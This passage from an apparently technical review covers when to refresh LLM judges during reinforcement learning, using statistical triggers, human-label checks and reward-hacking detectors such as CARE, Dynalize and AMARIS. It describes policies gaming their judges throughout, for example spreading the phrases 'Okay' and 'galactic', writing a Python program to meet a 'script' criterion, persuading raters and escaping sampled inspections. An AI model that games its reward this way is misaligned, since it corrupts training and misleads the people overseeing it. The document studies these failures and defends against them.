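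These figures also limit how much disagreement a trigger could have detected. After training, the Qwen3-4B and Gemma judges each accepted more than 90% of the wrong answers, so they disagreed on at most 18% of them. The Llama judge was stricter and must have disagreed with Qwen3-4B on at least 34%. That disagreement might have set off a trigger, but the results don't show how much the two judges disagreed before training.

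Zhou doesn't state whether the training judge was frozen. One model wrote the answers, judged them and received the training updates, so the judge may have changed along with the policy. Zhou also graded the answers to a smaller set of questions with a frozen copy of the original 4B model. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89%, so changes in the answers alone were enough to make a judge accept more wrong ones. None of the runs tested a refresh.

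The most effective remedy was to make the judge solve the problem itself. When told to recompute the answer and reject if unsure, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. It accepted 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, with the policy's answer still visible. Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, meaning that the judge's supposedly independent solution tends to follow the answer it is shown.

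A judge that solves problems independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. The method therefore works only for judges that can do the task. On programming problems, writing a solution first helped an 8-billion-parameter judge but made a 1.7-billion-parameter one slightly worse. The method also needs answers that can be matched exactly, which rules out most writing and advice tasks.

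### Setting a trigger on a second scorer

Suppose a second judge regrades 400 of the policy's latest answers at each check, and the two judges disagreed on 20% just after the last refresh. Chance would move that figure by about 2 points from one check to the next. If disagreement above 26% triggers a refresh, a single check would give a false alarm about once in 700 times, so a run with 100 checks would have roughly a 13% chance of at least one. If the true disagreement rate rose to 30%, a single check would detect it about 96% of the time.

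This trigger would suit faults that the second judge doesn't share, such as the maths program's rejection of unusual formats. It may also avoid unnecessary refreshes. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy, the judge's pass rate was inflated in three of five seeds and didn't rise in the other two, so a fixed schedule would have refreshed some judges that the policy wasn't exploiting.

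The disagreement rate is only a rough guide to harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that reward errors affect training differently, and that common measures of judge quality wrongly treat them all as harmful. People should therefore examine the disputed answers before retraining the judge. There would be at least 104 of these among the 400 when this trigger fires. Letting the second judge settle the disputes would take less human work, but the new judge would learn the second judge's mistakes, and the two would then be less likely to disagree when either was wrong.

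Checking only the disputed answers misses errors that both judges make. In Zhou's experiment, all three judge families accepted more than half of the wrong answers, so a developer also needs human labels for a random sample of the answers the judges agree on.

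## Refreshing when agreement with held-out human labels falls

Several judges can agree and still all be wrong, so a developer eventually has to check the judge against human labels. A trigger based on these labels fires when the judge's ratings of the policy's current answers no longer match people's ratings. Expert agreement fell in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, which suggests that such a trigger could work. But human labels are expensive, and a small sample can easily mislead.

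### Sampling, labelling and comparing

Each check has five steps:

1. The developer saves a copy of the current policy and draws prompts at random from the training set.
2. The saved policy writes two answers to each prompt, with the same sampling settings as in training.
3. People choose the better answer in each pair without seeing the judge's verdicts.
4. The judge scores the same pairs, and the developer counts how often it picks the same winner.
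5. If the share of matches is at or below a bound, the developer refreshes the judge.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends storing the judge's version and threshold with every sample. The developer can then tell whether a change in the results came from the judge, the scoring rule or the answers.

A fixed benchmark can't replace the fresh sample, because a frozen judge gets the same score on it no matter how the policy changes. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proves more generally that when the items and their human labels are fixed, only a change in the judge can shift its agreement with those labels.

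A saved set can instead help detect when a provider has changed the judge without saying so. Li's monitor re-scored one of 200 human-labelled items for every five new answers. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through, the monitor detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on chat answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. If both fresh answers and the saved set are checked, a fall in agreement with human labels on the fresh answers alone suggests that the policy has shifted, while a fall on the saved set means that the judge has changed.

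A developer can't reliably test a judge on the labels used to retrain it. A judge trained on 100 new labels might match 95 of them, partly because it has learned those particular pairs, but match human labels on only 80% of unseen pairs. A developer can use each label twice, first to test the current judge and later to train its successor, but the next check needs new labels.

A fair test of whether a refresh helped scores the old and new judges on the same new sample. Suppose true agreement is 80% and an unlucky sample shows 70%, triggering a refresh. The next sample will show 80% on average even if the refresh changed nothing, so if only the new judge is scored on it, the refresh will seem to have raised agreement by ten points.

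### Window size and bound

If the judge really agrees with people on 80% of pairs, the number of matches in a window of 100 labels has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. Suppose the trigger fires at 70 matches or fewer. The probability of a false alarm in one window is the binomial sum

Σ C(100, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(100−k), for k from 0 to 70,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k labels out of 100. The sum is 1.1%. That sounds safe, but the probability of at least one false alarm in 50 windows is 1 − (1 − 0.01125)^50, or 43%.

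The same rule is also slow to detect a real drop in agreement. If agreement falls to 70%, the rule fires in only 54% of windows, and it takes three windows to reach a 90% chance of detection. The table compares this rule with one that uses 400 labels and a bound of 75%.

| | 100 labels, 70 or fewer matches | 400 labels, 300 or fewer matches |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm in one window, true agreement 80% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
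| At least one false alarm in about 5,000 labels | 43% | 10% |
| Window fires if agreement falls to 75% | 15% | 52% |
| Window fires if agreement falls to 70% | 54% | 99% |

The larger windows are better by every measure in the table, but the developer has to wait for 400 labels to get the first result. Four windows of 100 use the same number of labels and would catch a fall to 70% about 95% of the time, often sooner. Raising the bound to 75% without enlarging the window would be a mistake, because 13% of windows would then give a false alarm.

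### CUSUM

A window rule uses only the current window's results, so three windows in a row with 73, 72 and 74 matches don't trigger it, although together they are strong evidence of a decline. CUSUM (cumulative sum) keeps a running total instead. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control.

After each label, the total changes as follows:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log(f₁(x_t) / f₀(x_t))).

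Here x_t is the latest result (match or mismatch), f₀ is its probability if the judge is sound, and f₁ is its probability if the judge has failed. The total starts at zero, and the trigger fires when it reaches a threshold. If a sound judge agrees with people 80% of the time and a failed one 70%, a match adds log(0.7/0.8) = −0.134 and a mismatch adds log(0.3/0.2) = 0.405. The average step is negative before the judge fails and positive afterward (*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, 2021), so the total stays near zero until the failure and then climbs.

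A mismatch counts about three times as much as a match, so a developer can add 3 to the total for each mismatch and subtract 1 for each match, never going below zero. The average step is −0.2 at 80% agreement and +0.2 at 70%. The next table gives the exact averages, rounded, for this version and the two window rules when the fall comes at the start of a window or when the CUSUM total is zero.

| Rule | Labels between false alarms | Labels needed to detect a fall to 70% |
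|---|---|---|
| 100-label windows | 8,900 | 186 |
| CUSUM, threshold 39 | 9,800 | 162 |
| 400-label windows | 46,500 | 405 |
| CUSUM, threshold 50 | 46,900 | 217 |

CUSUM does only slightly better than the small windows, but it needs about half as many labels as the large ones at the same false-alarm rate. The general reason, given in *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), is that the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the delay grows only linearly. Here, raising the threshold from 39 to 50 makes false alarms almost five times rarer and adds 55 labels to the delay.

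### Checks after every label

Running an ordinary statistical test after every new label, and refreshing the judge as soon as the result is significant, can trigger many unnecessary refreshes. A 5% error rate applies to a single test, and each further test is another chance of a false alarm. When Li used a rolling test at the 5% level this way, it gave a false alarm in 75% of the chat streams and 67% of the summary streams in which nothing had changed.

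Confidence sequences solve this problem. A 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one planned sample size, whereas a 95% confidence sequence has at least a 95% chance of containing it at every sample size at once. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, build a trigger from them. Applied to a judge, it works like this:

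1. Just after a refresh, the developer labels a reference sample and calculates an upper bound on the judge's error rate.
2. After each new label, the developer recalculates a lower bound on the error rate since the refresh.
3. The trigger fires when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a chosen tolerance.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the developer checks. The labels can arrive late or in batches.

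A betting game shows why this is possible. A gambler starts with 1 dollar. Each mismatch between the judge and a human label multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5, and each match multiplies it by 0.875. At 80% agreement, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the game is fair. Because the gambler also can't go into debt, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. If agreement is 70% from the start, the gambler typically reaches 20 dollars after a little over 100 labels. The logarithms of 1.5 and 0.875 are the two CUSUM steps, but CUSUM resets to zero whenever its total would go negative, so it will eventually give a false alarm.

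The guarantee makes the trigger less sensitive. In one simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1,000 reference labels left an uncertainty of about 2.5 points. If a judge had a measured error rate of 20% and the tolerance were 5 points, that uncertainty would mean the lower bound had to exceed 27.5% to set off the trigger. A judge whose agreement had fallen to 74%, an error rate of 26%, would probably never set it off.

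A long period of high agreement also slows detection, because the trigger tracks the average error rate since the start. If agreement is 80% for 2,000 labels and then drops to 70%, the average takes another 2,000 labels to reach 75%. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every label and firing when any of the tests does. But this only guarantees an average of 1/δ labels between false alarms, where δ is the error probability of each test. Guaranteeing an average of 10,000 labels requires a δ of 0.0001, which makes each test slower to fire.

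Li compared a new betting monitor with the older Page–Hinkley test, a close relative of CUSUM, on the saved items. After the change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash, the betting monitor detected the difference in 97% of chat streams and the Page–Hinkley test in 8%. On summaries, the figures were 83% and 40%. The monitor used the original judge's exact average score on the saved items. With fresh answers, a developer has to estimate that average, so the monitor's advantage could be smaller.

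### What changes when the policy is training

The CUSUM figures assume that agreement drops suddenly from 80% to 70%, but a policy usually learns to exploit a judge gradually. If agreement instead falls from 80% by half a point per 100 labels, the CUSUM total doesn't start trending upward until agreement drops below 75%, which takes 1,000 labels.

The window figures assume that the judge is equally likely to match each human label in a window. If raters need a week to label 400 pairs and the developer draws those pairs throughout the week, the measured agreement is an average over many versions of the policy. Drawing all 400 pairs from one saved copy avoids this, but the policy in training will have changed by the time the labels arrive.

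The labels should also be independent. Suppose the 100 pairs come from only 25 prompts, four pairs each, and the results for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the measured agreement rate is then 2.5 times as large, so the 100 labels are equivalent to only 40 independent ones. The false-alarm rate for one window rises from 1% to roughly 6 or 7%. Using a different prompt for each pair avoids the problem.

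A refresh creates another kind of dependence. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the error rate to drift but assume independent observations. During training, one set of labels can trigger a refresh, which changes the policy that writes the next set of answers. The developer should at least start a new test with a new reference sample after each refresh, since the old baseline belonged to a different judge. Each new test adds another chance of a false alarm, so ten independent tests at 5% each have about a 40% chance of producing at least one.

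Agreement can also fall when the judge has not got worse. As training makes the policy's answers more alike, more pairs become so close in quality that people might choose either one. If the judge still matches people on 80% of clear pairs but only 50% of close ones, and close pairs grow from none to 40% of the sample, agreement falls to 68%. A fixed threshold of 70% would then trigger a refresh that could do little to raise agreement.

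### Netflix's weekly check

A bound that moves with the raters' own disagreement can reduce such false alarms. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Netflix. A language model writes short explanations of why a viewer might like a title, and model judges pass or fail each explanation on three criteria. Their verdicts determine which explanations viewers see, and their feedback guides the writing model's revisions. The judges don't supply rewards for training that model, so the evidence doesn't cover a judge under pressure from a policy in training.

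The system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. People reviewed about 300 of them, which Kong and colleagues chose by stratified sampling: they took fixed shares from explanations that passed at once, passed after revision, or failed every attempt. They also favoured newer titles, where they expected drift to appear first. At least three raters labelled each explanation, and the majority label counted as correct. Kong and colleagues then scored the judge and each rater against the majority on three measures: how many bad explanations they caught, how many good ones they passed, and how often they gave the right reason for a failure. An alert follows if, on any measure,

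judge's score < mean of the raters' scores − 2 × standard deviation of the raters' scores.

The rule was applied both to the whole sample and to new titles alone. An alert starts a revision of the judge's rubric, and people review the new version before it is used.

Suppose three raters score 92%, 90% and 88% in an easy week. Their mean is 90% and their standard deviation is 2 points, so the bound is 86%. In a hard week they score 86%, 80% and 74%, and the bound falls to 68%. A judge that scores 80% in both weeks would trigger an alert in the easy week but not in the hard week, when it would match the raters' average.

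A fixed bound needs similar care because human raters also disagree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour by chatbots, the judge agreed with individual raters on 86.7% of labels, while pairs of raters agreed with each other on 88.9%. Neither rate would have met a fixed bound of 90%.

But a bound that falls when raters disagree is weakest on the hardest answers, where a policy may be most able to exploit the judge. In the hard week above, a judge could score 11 points below the average rater without triggering an alert, and it could do worse than nearly every rater week after week without triggering one either. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) sets a narrower limit when selecting judges, counting a judge as human-like only if its agreement is within one standard deviation of the human average.

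With only three raters, the bound is unreliable. If the raters' scores vary normally, a standard deviation calculated from three scores has a typical error of about 52%, so the bound can change a lot from week to week by chance. The method also puts the judge at a disadvantage, because each rater helps decide the majority label. If three raters and a judge each make independent errors on 20% of answers, each rater matches the majority 84% of the time and the judge only 74%. Comparing each rater with the majority of a separate group would be fairer but require more labels.

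Kong and colleagues report that the trigger for revising the judge has not yet fired in live use, because the judge stayed above the bound on every measure throughout a five-week test with tens of millions of viewers. The result suggests false alarms are manageable, but it can't show how quickly the trigger would detect a failing judge.

The weekly reviews were useful even without an alert, because reviewers found problems that barely affected the agreement scores. Some explanations met all three criteria but were still confusing, and some comparisons were between stand-up specials that shared surface labels but came from very different cultural contexts. When a pattern recurred, the company's writing experts revised the guidelines for both the raters and the judges.

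### The limits of human labels

At Lambert's lowest price of one dollar per label, 50 windows of 100 labels would cost $5,000, or $15,000 with three raters per pair. If the labels take two days to arrive and the policy trains for 500 steps a day, each result is for the policy as it was 1,000 steps earlier, and current agreement may already be lower. Pausing the run while people label the answers keeps the results current but leaves the computers idle.

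A language model can supply some of the labels if people correct its errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines many machine labels with a few true ones. Suppose a language model estimates that the judge is wrong on 15% of 1,500 answers. On another 100 answers, it estimates 16%, while people find 22%. The corrected estimate is 15 + (22 − 16) = 21%. This correction removes the average bias even if the machine labels are poor, but the machine labels reduce random error only if they tend to agree with the true ones.

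Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a question-answering model, with one true label and 15 machine labels at each step. After they introduced harder questions, the model's average error crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 without the machine labels and step 500 with them. With GPT-4.1 as the labelling model, it came at about step 450. This is a useful improvement, but even the earliest alarm came about 170 steps after the error crossed the limit.

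Raters may also change, as new staff apply the guidelines differently or experienced raters become stricter. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that corrections to a judge's scores were unreliable on measures where the human scores depended on who did the rating. When agreement falls at the business described in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026), staff investigate the raters as well as the judge. The first reviewer doesn't see the judge's verdict, but a second reviewer, who settles disagreements, reads the judge's reasoning before deciding. That could bias the final labels towards the judge and make agreement look better than it is.

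The policy may also learn to persuade the raters. Suppose the judge approves 20 wrong answers in a sample of 100 and raters catch 15 of them. If the judge and raters agree on everything else, agreement is 85%. Later the judge approves 40 wrong answers, but they are so convincing that raters catch only 12. Agreement rises to 88% even though the judge now approves twice as many wrong answers. Giving raters more time, reference material or relevant expertise would help, but it would make each label more expensive.

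An average can hide a decline in one subject. In Li's experiments, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, but one that tracked each topic separately did. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) likewise found judges whose confidence scores looked reasonable overall but were unreliable in particular subjects. But dividing 300 labels among six topics leaves 50 for each, and at 80% agreement, the rate measured on 50 labels has a standard deviation of nearly 6 percentage points. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* also found that the size of a gap in accuracy was a poor predictor of how much recalibrating the judge would help, so a developer should test the refresh on held-out answers before relying on it.

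Rare exploits are even harder to find. If an exploit appears in 1% of answers, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it, and finding one case lowers agreement by only one percentage point. If the judge is always wrong about these answers and agrees with people on 80% of the rest, the exploit would have to appear in 12.5% of answers before overall agreement fell to 70%. A developer can look for it sooner by also labelling some of the highest-scoring answers. If all the 1% of answers with the exploit are in the top 5% by score, they make up one in five of that group, and 20 labels drawn at random from it would miss them only about 1% of the time. These labels should be counted separately from the random sample, because the judge's highest scores include many of its overestimates even when it is working normally.

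## Refreshing when signs of reward hacking appear

A developer who reads the policy's highest-scoring answers may find an exploit long before it lowers the judge's average agreement with people. Reading answers by hand is slow, so several recent systems use a language model or a second judge to look for signs of reward hacking and change the reward in response.

### Two judges moving apart

One sign comes from grading the same answers with the training judge and with a stronger judge that is too expensive to use on every answer. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained policies of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions with rubrics. The training judge was GPT-4o mini. The gold judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. Every 20 steps, both judges graded the policy's answers to questions from outside the training set. The researchers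 tracked four quantities:

- The gold score is the share of the rubric that the gold judge marks as met.
- The gap is the training judge's score minus the gold score.
- The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the gold judge rejects.
- The full-rubric reward on the training questions shows whether a remedy has merely slowed learning.

For the largest policy on medical questions, the training judge's score and the gold judge's score rose together until about step 240. The gold score then fell from its peak of 31.2% while the training judge's score kept rising, to 72%, which widened the gap from 29 points to 44. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak by step 600.

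The overclaim fraction shows where the gap comes from. With each medical criterion weighted equally at step 600, the training judge accepted 87.7% and the gold judge 48.7%. This 39-point gap arises because the training judge wrongly accepted 41.5% of the criteria and wrongly rejected only 2.5%. Because the fraction counts individual criteria, developers can also use it to identify which ones to rewrite.

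The clearest sign of reward hacking is that the gold judge's score falls while the training judge's score rises. The size of the gap between them is hard to interpret, because one judge may simply be more lenient. If the training judge always scores 25 points above the gold judge, and their scores rise from 50% and 25% to 60% and 35%, the gap is large throughout even though the answers have improved. A constant bias can't make one score rise while the other falls. In the medical run, a trigger set at a gap of 25 points would have fired while both scores were still rising. The gap can also widen without reward hacking, for example if the training judge's score rises by 10 points and the gold judge's by 6.

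Even that sign could be misleading if the gold judge's bias depends on the kind of answer. If it scores bulleted lists too low, its scores will fall as the policy uses more of them, even if the content doesn't get worse. Yang and colleagues therefore also looked at the answers, and found that late in training they consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and that every late science answer ran to the length limit. This supports the gold judge's scores, although most settings had only one training run.

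Checking every 20 steps also delays the refresh. A developer who waits for three lower gold scores in a row, to avoid reacting to noise, would refresh the medical judge no earlier than step 300.

### Patterns in the answers

A developer can check for some signs of reward hacking without a second judge. To test whether scores rise with length, the developer can take the 16 answers to one prompt and compare the average length of those scoring above the group's mean with that of the rest. If the higher-scoring answers are 120 words longer on average across many prompts, the judge is rewarding length or something that comes with it. Longer answers may be better, so people still need to compare long and short answers with similar content. Because the test compares answers to the same prompt, the difference can't be due to some prompts needing longer answers than others.

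A developer can track a repeated phrase by giving the same held-out prompts to successive versions of the policy and counting how many answers contain it. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, using policies trained against frozen reward models. In a counselling task, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. In a story-writing task, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The policy's private reasoning also changed, although the reward model didn't score it. The share of reasoning traces that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%.

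Opening a single reply with "Okay" is harmless, but the phrase becomes a sign of reward hacking when it spreads to conversations that have little in common. A developer who doesn't know which phrase to count can watch for a fall in the policy's entropy. This fall shows that the policy's answers are becoming more uniform, but it doesn't identify the pattern.

### New criteria for every batch

The simplest way to respond to such signs is to keep writing new criteria. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained a policy of 8 billion parameters to search for sources and write long research answers. Their method works as follows:

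1. Before training, a language model searches the web for each question and writes an initial set of criteria, which stays in use throughout the run.
2. At every training step, the policy writes several answers to each question in the batch.
3. The language model reads these answers, the search results behind them and the current criteria. It then writes positive criteria for strengths or new information, and negative criteria for undesirable behaviour, such as copying sources word for word to improve citation scores.
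4. The judge scores the answers. The program deletes any added criterion that gives every answer the same score, ranks the rest by the standard deviation of their scores, and keeps only a fixed number from the top.

The system writes criteria for every question it samples, so no threshold triggers an update. The answers determine what the criteria contain and which ones are kept.

The ranking rule can delete a criterion just when the exploit it prohibits has taken over. Suppose there are eight answers and a negative criterion prohibits copying. If four answers copy, the criterion's standard deviation is 0.5. If one copies, it is 0.33, so criteria that divide the answers more evenly may displace this one. If all eight copy, it is zero, and the program deletes the criterion. The policy learns nothing from a criterion that every answer violates anyway, but deleting it means that the language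 model has to detect the copying again later.

Reinforcement learning with these criteria raised the average score on four research benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Tongyi DeepResearch, a larger open model, scored 50.0. The 53.9 was the policy's score before reinforcement learning, so the 11.7-point gain combines the effect of the training itself with the effect of changing the criteria.

### Using the history of the run

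Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, compared changing and frozen criteria more directly. AMARIS lets a language model decide what kind of update the rubric needs, based on the current answers and on records from earlier in the run. In its standard setting, with one rubric for all prompts, it does the following at every step:

1. A language model analyses each answer for signs of reward hacking, flaws in the rubric and skills that the policy should learn next.
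2. A second model combines these analyses into a summary of the batch.
3. The system retrieves the last four summaries and searches its records for similar problems and earlier attempts to fix them.
4. The second model chooses a defensive update if the policy is exploiting the rubric, a harder standard if the policy has mastered the current one, or maintenance if neither applies. It can add, reword, delete, reweight, merge or split criteria.

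Defensive updates dominated early in training, harder standards came in the middle, and the rubric was mostly stable towards the end.

The researchers trained the same policy of about 7 billion parameters under four conditions. The table shows three of the seven benchmarks.

| Criteria used in training | GPQA-Diamond (science) | HealthBench (medicine) | WritingBench (writing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial criteria, frozen | 38.9 | 33.7 | 57.1 |
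| Updated without records of earlier steps | 39.1 | 33.9 | 57.4 |
| Final criteria from an AMARIS run, frozen | 40.9 | 35.5 | 59.9 |
| Updated with records | 41.2 | 35.5 | 60.3 |

Updating from the current batch alone barely improved on never updating. The gains were 0.1 to 0.3 points across the benchmarks, no larger than the variation Wu and colleagues saw when they repeatedly tested one trained policy. Signs of reward hacking in a single batch may be too weak to guide a good update, or the system may have kept reversing its own changes.

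In the third row, policies trained from the start on the final criteria, with no updates, achieved between 70% and 100% of the full system's gain, depending on the benchmark. Most of the benefit therefore came from having better criteria rather than from changing them at the right time. But the developer needs a complete run to discover those criteria, and they may not suit a different policy.

### Comparing the best answer with a reference

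A language model that looks for exploits needs some idea of what an honest answer looks like. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, provide one reference answer for each prompt. GPT-4.1 wrote these references with the criteria in view, and the researchers kept only those that two other models both accepted. During training, CARE takes four steps each time a prompt comes up:

1. The judge scores the policy's answers against the prompt's criteria, and the system selects the highest-scoring one.
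2. A language model compares that answer with the reference, looking only at criteria the answer supposedly meets.
3. If the answer exploits a criterion, the model rewrites the criterion or adds a prohibition. Any later answer that breaks a prohibition gets a reward of zero.
4. If the model finds no exploit, it identifies the most important difference in quality between the two answers and uses it to sharpen a criterion.

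One prompt was for a sports broadcast script, but the criterion required only "a script", and the policy wrote a Python program. After comparing the program with the reference, the system prohibited programming scripts. In another case, answers about music and plant growth met a requirement for "specific studies" without naming any, so the system began to require at least two named studies or experiments.

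The zero reward matters because an average would let the policy offset a violation by meeting other criteria. If all nine criteria counted equally, an answer that met eight ordinary criteria and broke one prohibition would still earn 8/9, or about 0.89.

With a 7-billion-parameter base model, CARE scored 10.7 on the Arena-Hard-2.0 benchmark, compared with 2.0 for training on fixed criteria. On InfoBench, an instruction-following test, CARE scored 83.9 and training on fixed criteria scored 81.2. A separate judge also compared the policy's answers with the references. With fixed criteria, the policy's win rate peaked around step 100 of 300 and then fell. Adding two general rules against reward hacking delayed the decline to about step 220. With CARE, the win rate kept rising to the end of training and reached 47%.

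Both kinds of update contributed. When the system only sharpened criteria, the win rate rose quickly but fell after about step 200. When it only repaired exploits, the win rate stayed fairly steady at a lower level.

Bad detection can make repairing the criteria worse than leaving them unchanged. When the repair-only version had the reference, the system's decisions about hacking matched those of other frontier models 95.2% of the time and those of human reviewers 99.1% of the time. Without the reference, these figures fell to 65.3% and 67.1%, and the InfoBench score fell from 82.9 to 77.4, below the 81.2 achieved with unchanged criteria.

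### Penalties that come and go

Baldo and colleagues leave the judge's weights unchanged and subtract penalties from its score. Their system, Dynalize, inspects the policy's answers every five training steps:

1. It draws 32 answers at random from the previous batch, two for each of 16 prompts.
2. GLM 5.2, a large language model, reads them with their reward-model scores and the current penalties. It looks for undesirable behaviour in answers that scored above the average for their prompt, since training will reinforce those.
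3. The system accepts at most one new penalty, and only if the behaviour appears in answers to at least two prompts. Another check rejects penalties that overlap with existing ones.
4. The system retires a penalty when none of the sampled answers shows the behaviour any longer.

A smaller model checks every training answer against the active penalties. The reward is

r = r_RM − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply),

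where r_RM is the reward model's score. An answer that scores 2.0 but asks several questions at once and opens with filler would receive 1.0 if both penalties were active. Training continues during the inspection, and the new list takes effect with the next batch after it is ready.

The next table shows the benchmark scores of a policy with 35 billion parameters over 200 steps.

| Task and reward | Best score | Score at step 200 |
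|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Story writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Story writing, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

The penalties raised the best score and greatly reduced the later decline, but a small decline remained in both tasks. The reward model's own average score was lower with penalties, as expected if they prevented the policy from exploiting it. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the benchmark, so the researchers had two other models regrade the counselling conversations. Both also favoured the penalised policy. The baseline had no penalties, so the comparison doesn't show whether a fixed list written in advance would have worked as well.

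### Regular inspections, conditional updates

None of these systems waits for an alarm before looking. They inspect answers at regular intervals, and what they find determines the update.

| System | What it inspects | When | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | All answers to each prompt and their search results | Every step | Adds criteria and drops those that separate the answers least |
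| AMARIS | Every answer and records of earlier steps | Every step | Repairs the rubric, raises the standard or leaves it alone |
| CARE | The best-scoring answer and a reference | Each time a prompt comes up | Repairs an exploited criterion, or sharpens one |
| Dynalize | 32 sampled answers | Every five steps | Adds at most one penalty and retires unused ones |

Like a fixed schedule, this arrangement prevents the policy from delaying an inspection by avoiding behaviour that would trigger an alarm, though the policy can still hide an exploit from the inspector. The arrangement also allows small updates, such as adding one penalty, whereas retraining would replace the whole judge.

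Wu and colleagues tested update intervals between one and eight steps. Updating every two steps was slightly better than every step on several benchmarks. Intervals of four and six steps were worse, and eight steps recovered some of the loss. On six of the seven benchmarks, the results differed by no more than 0.7 points, which gives no strong reason to prefer any one interval in this range. The test doesn't cover intervals of hundreds of steps, which are more typical when developers retrain a judge.

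Running the inspection in the background matters more for speed. When training waited for each AMARIS update, a run took about 146 hours. Letting the policy train on criteria up to one version old cut this to about 80 hours, 5% longer than training with fixed criteria, and quality hardly changed. The analysis still uses about 2.7 million tokens per step.

Even with frequent inspection, updates can take a long time to affect training. CARE changes a prompt's criteria at once, but the change has no effect until that prompt comes up again. With 9,000 prompts and batches of 96, that takes about 94 steps. Each prompt appears about three times in a 300-step run, so usually only two revisions of its criteria can influence the policy. Changes to a shared rubric or penalty list take effect much sooner, but a mistake in them affects every prompt.

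Li and colleagues suggest making CARE more selective by running it periodically or only on answers likely to involve hacking. An easily measured sign such as length could then determine when to run the compute-intensive comparison.

### Changing criteria without inspecting anything

Yang and colleagues' own remedy changes the criteria at every step, without checking for signs of reward hacking. It randomly drops 30–50% of each rubric's criteria and scores all answers to a prompt on the rest. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is dropped, while an answer that is better in many ways still scores well.

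For the largest policy, leaving out about half the rubric's criteria raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. This change slowed the decline, but the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

The method works less well when several criteria reward the same feature. If two criteria both reward headings and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a group raises this to 50%, and in the experiments it improved gold scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

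Random removal doesn't try to detect exploits, so it can't miss one or raise a false alarm. An inspection system should do better than random removal to justify its extra work, and no published results settle whether any of the four does. Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most, and the gold score fell to 27.0%, below the 28.2% of ordinary training. They suggest that the extra weight went to the criteria the policy was learning to exploit. DR Tulu's ranking also favours criteria on which answers differ, so it may have a similar risk, although DR Tulu keeps adding new criteria.

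### Exploits that escape

An inspector can respond only to behaviour that appears in its sample and that it can describe. Suppose an exploit appears independently in 10% of answers. Dynalize's sample of 32 would then include it for at least two prompts about 84% of the time. At 2%, the chance is only 13%, so getting such a sample would take an average of nearly eight inspections, or about 38 training steps. The language model might also overlook the exploit. Baldo and colleagues accept that their method can't prevent an exploit before it shows up in the answers, and suggest looking for earlier traces in the policy's internal representations.

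Comparing two judges can reveal an exploit that nobody has described, but only if the stronger judge detects a problem. Judges from several model families can accept the same wrong answers, and in the reasoning-judge experiments an invented policy fooled even the gold judge. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk by using judges from different companies, and Li and colleagues reduced it by having people check the references. Neither precaution helps much if an answer is persuasive enough to mislead everyone who checks it.

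Harmless changes can also look like hacking. Dynalize's penalties for counselling replies covered overuse of dashes, cautious wording and reassurance that an exercise would not be a burden. A good counsellor might use any of these in moderation, but the checking model is given one conversation at a time, so it can't detect whether the habit has spread. To limit such mistakes, GLM 5.2 is instructed to propose narrow penalties that a normal, high-quality reply would not trigger, and it is allowed to propose none. A mistaken prohibition would be more damaging in CARE, because a single violation removes the whole reward.

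Removing one exploit can lead the policy to another. Baldo and colleagues tested this by retraining their counselling reward model on the behaviours Dynalize had found. They added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000, each pairing a high-scoring answer that triggered no penalties with an answer that triggered at least one. When they trained a policy on the new reward model alone, the policy's reward kept rising, but its benchmark score rose and then fell, as before. Running Dynalize again revealed mostly different exploits.

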